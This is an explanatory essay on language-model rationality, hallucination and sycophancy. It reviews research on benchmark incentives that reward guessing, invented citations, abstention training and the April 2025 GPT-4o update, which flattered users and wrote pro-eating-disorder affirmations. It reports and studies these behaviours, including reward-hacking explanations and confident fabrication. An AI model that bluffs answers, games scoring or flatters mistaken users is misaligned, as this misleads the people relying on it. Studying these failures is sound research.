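### Inconsistent text and the demand for truth

The text a language model learns from is full of contradictions, unlike the world people learn from. Suppose that in the training text, 80 per cent of the yes-or-no replies to a question asking whether a claim is true were "yes", as were 60 per cent of the replies to a question asking whether its denial is true. A model that gives these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.59 on the two questions. If it switched to 0.60 and 0.40, its loss would rise to 0.67. This switch would bring its credences closer to the truth whether the claim is true or false, but would make it worse at predicting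 the text.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a typical chatbot is subject to competing norms because it has been through both kinds of training. If it affirms both a claim and its denial, it may have failed to be consistent or succeeded in modelling inconsistent text. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone. To find out, they would have to control how consistent the training text is, which they can't do with text from the internet.

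Hase and colleagues therefore generated their own training text from Wikidata, a public database. It contained 204 million tokens about a hypothetical world with 100,000 facts, such as where a person studied and what job they had. For each fact, the text included ten plain sentences, at least six of them correct. Other sentences stated that a claim was true or false, or combined claims with "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues then trained a small model of 83 million parameters from scratch on this text.

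The model memorised more than 90 per cent of the facts, but it didn't learn to be consistent about them. The probabilities that a claim and its negation are true should add up to one. In this model the sum was off by 0.22 on average, and by 0.40 in the knuckle example. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in its training text, and they count this largely in favour of rational norms having an effect. Hase and colleagues, who include Hofweber, sound less positive about the experiment in their own paper, where they conclude that the model doesn't respect basic logical axioms.

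The figure of 0.22 is hard to interpret because the plain sentences and the true-or-false sentences contained errors, while the sentences with "not" were always labelled correctly. If seven of the ten sentences about a fact were right, a model that reproduced the text perfectly would give the claim a 0.7 chance of being true and its negation no chance, which is a gap of 0.3. So a gap of 0.22 might mean either that the model failed at logic or that it reproduced its text faithfully, an ambiguity the experiment was meant to remove.

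A more informative result concerns two probabilities that should match: the probability that the model completes a sentence with a given answer, and the probability that it calls the finished sentence true. These differed by 0.40 on average, even though Hase and colleagues had kept the proportions of the two kinds of sentence in line with each other. Inconsistent text is a poor explanation for this gap, and a lack of ability is a better one. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model lacks some basic logical skills that larger models have.

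Nobody had trained this model to be truthful, either. By Hofweber and colleagues' argument, it was arational, so no norm of consistency applied to it. To find out whether such a norm has any influence, researchers would have to train a copy of a model like this one further for truthfulness and see whether the copy became more consistent than its new training answers alone would explain.

Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of changing one of a model's facts by adjusting its parameters. They compared the model with an ideal reasoner that had seen the same text and updates its credences by the rules of probability. In one case they changed the college where a woman had studied, which should have made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer". The model gave the new college but did not change its answer about her occupation. When the ideal reasoner changed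 its answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time.

Hofweber and colleagues wouldn't call the change itself irrational, though it looks grossly so, because the model didn't weigh any evidence. Engineers altered it from outside, as a surgeon might alter a brain. If the model aims at truth, they would criticise the state it ends up in, because beliefs ought to be coherent however they came about.

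### What training selected for

The second and third steps of the argument against beliefs assume that a base model's states have no function except to help predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, offer a way to check this assumption. They apply to machines the theory of proper functions, which explains what a heart is for by what hearts did for an animal's ancestors. On their view, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Carrying that information is then the state's training function. They add that a state with such a function doesn't amount to knowledge or understanding.

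A language model gets its information about the world second-hand, from people's writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't regard this as an obstacle, since most people also learned what they know about enriched uranium from others. The harder condition to meet is that training must select for being right about the world. They call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and whether a prediction is correct depends on the text. But a model may also have an ultimate function, such as describing things accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. Fine-tuning on ratings for factual accuracy gives it such a function, because the model's states survive this training by helping to produce true answers.

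They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes do this alone. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict the moves in records of Othello, a board game. It developed internal states that encode which squares are empty and which player holds the others. When researchers altered these states so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Training selected the states because they carried information about the board, so a state that encodes a square incorrectly fails to perform the function it was selected for.

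Even if this job is only a means to predicting text, as Hofweber and colleagues could answer, the part that does it can still have its own standard. A heart's pumping is only a means to leaving descendants, yet a heart that can't pump is defective even in an animal with many descendants. Their third step is therefore too strong for Othello, though it is more convincing for knuckles. Everything in a record of legal moves depends on the board, but what people write about knuckles depends on what they have heard, so a base model's states probably proved useful by tracking the hearsay.

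One objection to this account is that fine-tuning is a small addition to extensive pre-training. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a system is about the world, when base models are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about the world are separate matters. Simple animals have such states, and a complicated system might do remarkable things without any. In a later blog post, they add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens the premise that it is marginal.

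A thought experiment in their own paper raises a harder problem. Two models have exactly the same parameters, but one got them through pre-training followed by fine-tuning for accuracy, and the other got them through pre-training alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. If asked about knuckles, both would produce credences of 0.80 and 0.60. On the training-function view, the first model's states ought to be accurate and aren't, while the second model's corresponding states may not be about knuckles at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. On their view, a model that got the same parameters by chance, with no training, would be like the copy of a man assembled in a swamp: it would have no functions and could make no mistakes.

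That position is consistent, and most judgments about history work similarly, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But it means that nobody can tell whether a model is irrational without knowing how its developers trained it, which companies often don't disclose.

### What people believe and what is true

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that selection history matters but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a base model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what humans believe, as expressed in text and raters' judgments. On this view, the states do not represent the world itself before or after fine-tuning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that models have access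 to truths only through the people who supply their text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) contrasts a language model with a frog. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, regardless of what anyone thinks about shadows. A language model has no such contact with the things it describes, and its connection to the world comes from its human raters.

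The argument is strong where raters are wrong. Suppose most raters wrongly think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They will rate an answer that agrees with them above a true one, so training favours states that track their opinion over states that track the truth. Where raters are right, both kinds of state do equally well. Truth therefore affects the reward only by affecting what raters believe, and if a state's function is whatever explains its reward, its function is to track those beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human feedback might connect a model only to what raters believe.

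But not all feedback comes from opinion. A rater who checks the medical literature before scoring an answer may reward one she didn't expect, and that literature is based partly on X-rays of people's hands. In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention systems that combine vision, language and movement, in which training selects some internal states because they help choose successful actions. If a robot drops the cup it was supposed to move, it has failed whatever a rater thinks. How closely a model's states track the facts would then depend on how its developers scored it, and might vary by subject within the same model.

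Even if the states do track people's beliefs, they can still be defective. Each consistent rater's credences in the claim and in its denial add up to 1, so the average credences of consistent raters do too. Credences of 0.80 and 0.60 therefore can't accurately represent those averages. They could reflect raters who contradict themselves, or raters who saw only one of the two questions and gave high marks to any confident "yes". In that case the model has correctly copied an inconsistency. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, these states wouldn't be beliefs either way, because matching what people think is a different standard from truth.

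### Judging a model by what people use it for

The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes identifying a system's function without reference to its training. AI systems are artefacts, and what an artefact is for depends on people's purposes. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a clinic uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering factual questions, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

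This is difficult to extend to a model's internal parts. Nobody designs them one by one, and the engineers usually don't know what they do, so it is hard to see how anyone could intend them to do anything. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper concludes that forming plates was the minerals' function because that was how they helped the concrete survive. Likewise, a part of a model has the function of carrying information about joints if that is how it helps the model answer questions about joints. If the part fails to carry that information, it misrepresents the joints.

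The main advantage claimed for this view is that it suits people who study the internals of models. They mostly want to know why a model fails at its present job and how to improve it, and they care about its training history only as far as it helps with that. The view also treats the two models with identical parameters the same way, provided that people use them for the same thing.

The choice of view can reverse the verdict on the credences about knuckles. The table applies each view to two models that both give 0.80 and 0.60.

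| View | Base model that a clinic uses to answer patients | Model fine-tuned for truthfulness that a novelist uses to write a family quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives states a function of tracking the world | Arational, at least about knuckles | Irrational |
| Fine-tuning ties states to what people believe | Arational | A bad record of opinion if the raters were consistent, otherwise possibly a good one |
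| Use gives states their function | Malfunctioning | Working properly |

The proposal has difficulty with parts that have never worked. A mineral in one crumbling block of concrete still has its function because the same mineral performs that function in other blocks. Likewise, a part of a model that carries accurate information about most joints but fails on knuckles can misrepresent knuckles. But if a model has always been wrong about joints, no part of it has ever helped to answer questions by carrying information about them. No part then has that function, so none can misrepresent joints. One could still say that the model as a whole is failing the clinic, but not that anything inside it is false.

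Another objection is that what counts as a malfunction changes with the user. Suppose the clinic and the novelist share one model. When the clinic uses it in the morning, its two contradictory answers about knuckles are a fault. When the novelist uses it in the afternoon, those answers make a convincing argument between two sisters, so the same internal states are working properly even though the model hasn't changed. If both use it at the same moment, a single state both misrepresents and works properly. And if a swindler uses the model to write false medical advice, its true answers count as malfunctions.

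A defender could dismiss much of this. A knife can be too blunt for surgery but fine for butter, and nobody finds that mysterious. Similarly, "malfunctioning" would be short for "malfunctioning as a medical adviser". The training-function view also makes the verdict depend on something outside the model, though a model's training history doesn't change from one user to the next.

Another way to get a stable verdict is to count only the designers' purposes. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false because its programmers designed it to produce true sentences. A thermostat's temperature display can be true in the same way, though the thermostat has no intentions. On this view, neither the swindler's purposes nor the clinic's determine what the model is for. And if a base model's designers wanted only a good predictor of text, its outputs about knuckles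 again don't have to be right.

The comparison with a knife works for judging whether the model is fit for a job, which is the intended standard, but not for judging whether its beliefs are rational. An actor hired to play a man who thinks the Earth is flat still believes that it is round, and if he privately believed both, he would be irrational whether or not he was acting. If the model has beliefs, their rationality likewise doesn't depend on whether the clinic or the novelist is using it. A deployment function can therefore show that the model is a bad medical adviser, but not that it is an irrational believer.

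## A chatbot that invents a birthday

In May 2025, researchers asked a chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to give a date only if it knew. The chatbot was DeepSeek-V3, one of the best at the time whose parameters anyone could download. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three answers were wrong. Even someone who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two were wrong, because the three dates were different.

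The model that contradicted itself about knuckles might have been copying a contradiction in its training text. Copying is a less likely explanation here, since few texts can have mentioned Kalai's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the case to introduce a different account of *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. They argue that pre-training produces such errors even when the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

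### Errors from text that contains none

The argument about pre-training connects producing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

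error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model's output is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the total probability of those statements in the source of the text.

Suppose the training text omits one person's birthday. The model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 false dates, a date needs a probability above 1/364 to count as valid, so none does. The model therefore classifies every false date correctly and the true date incorrectly. The true date makes up half the quiz, so the quiz error rate is 1/2. Because no date counts as valid, δ is zero, and the theorem implies that the model generates a false date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7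 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, which is the same to one decimal place.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The theorem allows for this because such a model would put all its probability on a reply that texts about birthdays seldom contain, which would make δ close to 1. Pre-training tends to make δ small, however, because whenever δ isn't zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of the statements it counts as valid up or down. The theorem's result therefore applies to base models, but developers can later modify a model so that the result no longer holds. OpenAI stresses in its summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

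The share of birthdays a base model gets wrong depends on the share that appear only once in its training text. If a naturalist nets a hundred butterflies and twenty are the only ones of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and Vempala (2024) connected it to hallucinations in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

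The exact bound, with s for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, if s is 20 per cent, the bound is 18 per cent with 100 million examples and 8 per cent with a million. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate is barely above s when there is plenty of text, so the bound is close to the best possible.

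The theory fits country capitals, which appear in many texts and which models rarely get wrong. It fits books and articles less well. Most publications are mentioned repeatedly, in reference lists and on their writers' web pages, yet models often cite ones that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would.

A base model that assigns equal probability to all 365 dates has done as well as possible by the training standard, and those probabilities accurately reflect its lack of information about the birthday. A falsehood appears only when the software picks one of those dates at random and prints it as an answer.

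### Tests on which a blank never scores

Developers use post-training, the stages after pre-training, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive to how the field scores its tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

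"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of them, including GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the other, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users out of ten. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

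The same four researchers published a later version of the paper in *Nature* in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) keeps the theorems and adds experiments on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of them correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8 per cent, because GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer when it would have been wrong.

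### How sure to be before answering

The obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose answer has a probability c of being right expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds t.

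| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure of 3.

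A penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer cancels the expected gain from a blind guess at a birthday. Someone who is 40 per cent sure should keep answering until the penalty reaches two thirds of a point. A small penalty therefore removes the incentive for wild guesses but not for most ordinary ones.

Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*, because no single threshold suits every use. For example, inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. The original birthday question contained a rough threshold in the words "if you know". A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right falls short of that threshold on any reasonable reading, so the three dates fail the intended standard.

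### The rational test-taker

Some writers nonetheless conclude that the model acts rationally. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, compares it to a pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin. Writing "Thomas Edison" might earn a point and risks only embarrassment, which models don't feel. Alexander argues that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so guessing is always the rational strategy, and that models in ordinary use follow the strategies they learned in training. On this view, hallucinations are evidence of a gap between the reward and what users want, not of stupidity.

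This misdescribes pre-training. As one reader of Astral Codex Ten replied, a model's loss in pre-training depends on how much probability it gave to the right token, not on whether a single guess was right. Overconfident guesses therefore raise the loss heavily. If every date is equally likely, a model that gives 1 January a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other dates has an average loss of about 10.5, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the dates has a loss of 5.9.

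It also penalizes "I don't know", for a different reason. Suppose that when a text raises the question of someone's birthday, the writer gives a date nine times in ten and otherwise admits ignorance. A model that matches these proportions and spreads the dates evenly has an average loss of 5.6. One that admits ignorance 99 times in 100 has a loss of 9.5. Giving dates leads to the lower loss because writers usually give them, even if the model has no chance of producing the right one. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, explains invented court cases in the same way. Lawyers cite cases in real briefs and never write that they don't know any, so a made-up case is closer to the real text than an admission of ignorance would be.

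Post-training looks more like an exam, but benchmarks aren't the training signal. Kalai and colleagues claim only that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and algorithms, and developers can select for other qualities too. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, whereas right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing.

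In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala makes the stronger claim that post-training itself penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. That could be true of some rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that a reward model trained on their ratings learns this preference. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that raters who don't know the answer also mistake a plausible invention for the truth. It also asks why, if developers train for benchmarks, leading models now hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores climb. Its writer asked newer models the birthday question. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date. DeepSeek's current model invented a date three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the question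 offered that option.

The best attempt to test the role of reward is Naboulsi's (2026) *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some from before post-training and some from after its various stages. Post-training raised the rate of invented references from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

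Both results are what one would expect if the reward had favoured answers that look well supported. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest on the questions where models had the most incentive to invent, and it wasn't. To separate incentive from inability, the study compared questions about real but obscure works with questions that no real work answers. Models can seldom give a true reference for either, but the honest replies to the two would differ. A model that has learned to follow instructions will produce something that looks like a source when a user asks for one, which could explain the other results. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and a proof would require changing the reward during training.

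Even if training did reward guessing, nobody is grading the model when a customer asks it for a birthday. Alexander's answer is that the model keeps doing what it learned to do. That would explain the guess without making it sensible. Similarly, the danger from hawks explains why a caged starling gives up food to stay near its flock, but the starling still goes short of food. A student who has learned to fill in every blank on exams might likewise name a blood group at random when a nurse asks for his, and his schooling would explain the answer but not justify giving it to a nurse.

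The word "strategy" also suggests that the model decides to guess. *If Anyone Builds It* warns against this inference. Training strengthened whatever machinery produced confident text, and that machinery might include a motive to imitate people, several motives that together have the same effect, or nothing that should be called a motive. By the own-aim standard, a model with a motive to imitate people might be rational to give a date, while a model without motives would be arational.

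Alexander does offer evidence that the model knows it is guessing. Researchers have seen internal features related to deception become active during hallucinations. Another reader replied that human brain activity can also differ between true and false memories when the person reports both in the same way. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage *confabulate*, or sincerely report things that never happened. A model's internal activity could therefore differ between true and false answers without the model knowing which is which.

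### How often models guess

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models without mentioning how they would mark the answers. The *Nature* paper reports average scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each error, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. The last column shows the share of questions each model answered wrongly, rather than left unanswered, out of those it didn't get right.

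| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The same calculation gives 97 per cent for o4-mini and 25 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Both models come from the same company, and a difference this large is hard to explain if every developer faces the same pressure from the same leaderboards. These figures measure guessing only roughly, because some wrong answers probably came from misinformation that the model had learned thoroughly, and some right answers must have been lucky guesses.

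Leaving out information a model needs is a cleaner way to make it guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 142 factual questions in complete and incomplete forms. A question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered 98.3 per cent of the complete questions. They asked for clarification or declined on only 33.7 per cent of the incomplete ones and answered the rest, and 52.0 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 per cent for complete questions. All five models asked for clarification about equally often, unlike the models in the SimpleQA test.

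A reader could seldom tell from the wording that an answer was a guess. The models mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 5.7 per cent of their answers to incomplete questions. Across both kinds of question, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements, and only about 2 per cent of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3 against 22.3 per cent), although they had much less information.

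### Telling the model what a mistake costs

A test-taker who guesses because wrong answers carry no penalty should stop when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues tested this by adding the marking scheme to each SimpleQA question. When they told GPT-5-mini that only right answers counted and that it should always guess, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent under the same instructions. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9 per cent of the extra guesses were right, so declining those questions before had been reasonable.

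The four leading models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points a question when the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't, and Grok 4 averaged 0.22 and 0.02. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models still answered far too often. Each averaged below zero and would have scored more by never answering.

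By the own-aim standard, this failure could come from either a false belief or irrationality. Suppose a model aims to score well, wrong answers carry a penalty of 3, and its answers are right only 70 per cent of the time. If it is 95 per cent confident in them, it acts sensibly on a false belief about its own accuracy. If it is only 70 per cent confident and answers anyway, it is irrational. Average scores can't distinguish these cases, and whether a model has such beliefs at all is a further question.

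The models didn't use the best evidence available to them that an answer might be wrong. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed, and counted the model as abstaining if they didn't. Anyone could have used the same check to catch the three birthdays. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would lower the model's score, while one that also subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer would raise it from 0.43 to 0.52.

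### Whether the answers aim at truth

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the test-taker comparison's assumption that the model is trying to be right. The article builds on a 2024 paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* and uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar wants to hide it. It argues that chatbots can't care about anything, and that if they aim at anything, it is to produce text that sounds human. It therefore objects to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a faculty for perceiving the world has briefly failed. On this view, a chatbot would be bullshitting even if it gave Kalai's birthday correctly.

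The description suits a base model, which gives dates because writers give dates. It is harder to apply to GPT-5-mini. If nothing in the model's workings depended on the truth, it would refuse questions it could answer as often as those it couldn't. But it got more than four in ten of the questions it answered right, and would have got only about one in ten of the refused questions right. Whether the model answers therefore depends on how likely it is to be right, which the article's account leaves out, though this need not mean that the model cares about the truth.

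The charge of bullshit still identifies a difference that the exam comparison misses. People normally take a plain answer to a question as something the speaker knows, but they don't take an exam answer that way, because everyone understands that candidates guess. The kind standard for a factual assertion is therefore stricter than the one for an exam answer, and a date drawn at random fails it even the one time in 365 that the date is correct. Saying "I don't know, but if I had to guess, 1 January" would meet the standard.

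### Training a model to abstain

If guessing is a response to incentives, changing the reward should reduce it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. For a threshold t, the reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalties above. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer earned 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85. The researchers trained the model in four ways, three times each, and tested it at two thresholds not used in training. The changes to training they compared gave no consistent improvement.

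Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate adapted copy of the model to judge whether each answer was right, leaving the answering model unchanged. The system showed an answer only if the copy's estimate of the probability that it was right exceeded the threshold. They compared this selector with the original model's judgment of its answers, after correcting that judgment for general overconfidence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector let through more answers than the original model's judgment did (30.9 per cent instead of 20.2), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5 per cent instead of 23.0). On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector also did better than the original model's judgment but scored lower than a system that never answered.

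The result is only weak evidence against the incentive account, because the training by reward used just 504 questions. The selector learned from 2,000, and developers train commercial models for far longer. The result does show that the right incentive isn't enough by itself. A model also has to learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and what it learns on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

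Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internals of ten small open models to find the point at which they go wrong. They used questions that a model ought to decline, such as those with no definite answer or those about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. The sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or admit ignorance in 97.6 per cent of cases.

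The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it still favoured answering an average of 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for one model to 41 per cent for another.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by giving each component of a network an adjustable gate, like a dimmer switch. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions while pushing them all towards open or closed, and noted which ones resisted. In the median model, about 5 per cent of the components mattered. Components in the earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it. But weakness can't be the full explanation, because amplifying the later components even a thousandfold left the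 number of unsupported answers largely unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. To support this, they trained a small additional network to decide, from the activity of these components, whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own. The pupil who writes "Thomas Edison" has no better information and might gain a point, but these models had information that could have improved their decisions. When a question has no answer, a guess also earns no points, even on a test that never penalizes mistakes.

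## An assistant that agrees with mistaken users

A chatbot can also give a false answer to a question it would have answered correctly if the user had not given an opinion. Models that agree with or flatter users they should correct are called *sycophantic*. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

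According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote the affirmations they requested, celebrating hunger and dizziness.

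OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers can show how a minor signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.2 points higher than an agreeing reply, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points lower. Agreement then earns more reward once the thumbs signal has more than about 29 per cent of the total weight.

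The model did well on OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests of ability and behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and stated preferences, much the same evidence that had skewed the training. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

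OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so the update failed the intended standard. It probably did well by the training standard, which would make this a case of objective misspecification. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal.

### From ratings to a reward

Raters usually compare two replies and choose the better one, and the *reward model* that learns to predict their choices gives each reply a number r. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is

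P(a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Suppose a user is mistaken, and 60 per cent of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake. To predict that rate, the reward model has to score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when developers train a chatbot on such a reward. As in the earlier example with three answers, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(λr), where λ is the strength of optimisation. A chatbot that agreed with the mistaken user 30 per cent of the time before training agrees 39 per cent of the time at λ = 1, 76 per cent at λ = 5 and 96 per cent at λ = 10. So a mild preference among raters can lead the chatbot to agree with the mistaken user nearly every time.

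A majority of raters isn't always enough to produce this effect. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60 per cent of comparisons with nine of ten possible corrections, but only 1 per cent with the tenth, which is unusually well worded. The agreeing reply still wins 54 per cent overall, but its reward is 0.09 lower than the average for the corrections, because the formula gives a lot of weight to a near-certain defeat. Weak optimisation would then make agreement less common.

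Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also show that the smallest change to training that stops agreement from rising is a penalty on replies that agree with a false claim. In the 60 per cent example, the penalty is 0.41 and agreement stays at 30 per cent. Applying the penalty requires a program that detects agreement, and a chatbot trained against such a program may learn to exploit its errors.

### Whether raters favour agreement

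Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features and tested which features predicted the replies raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

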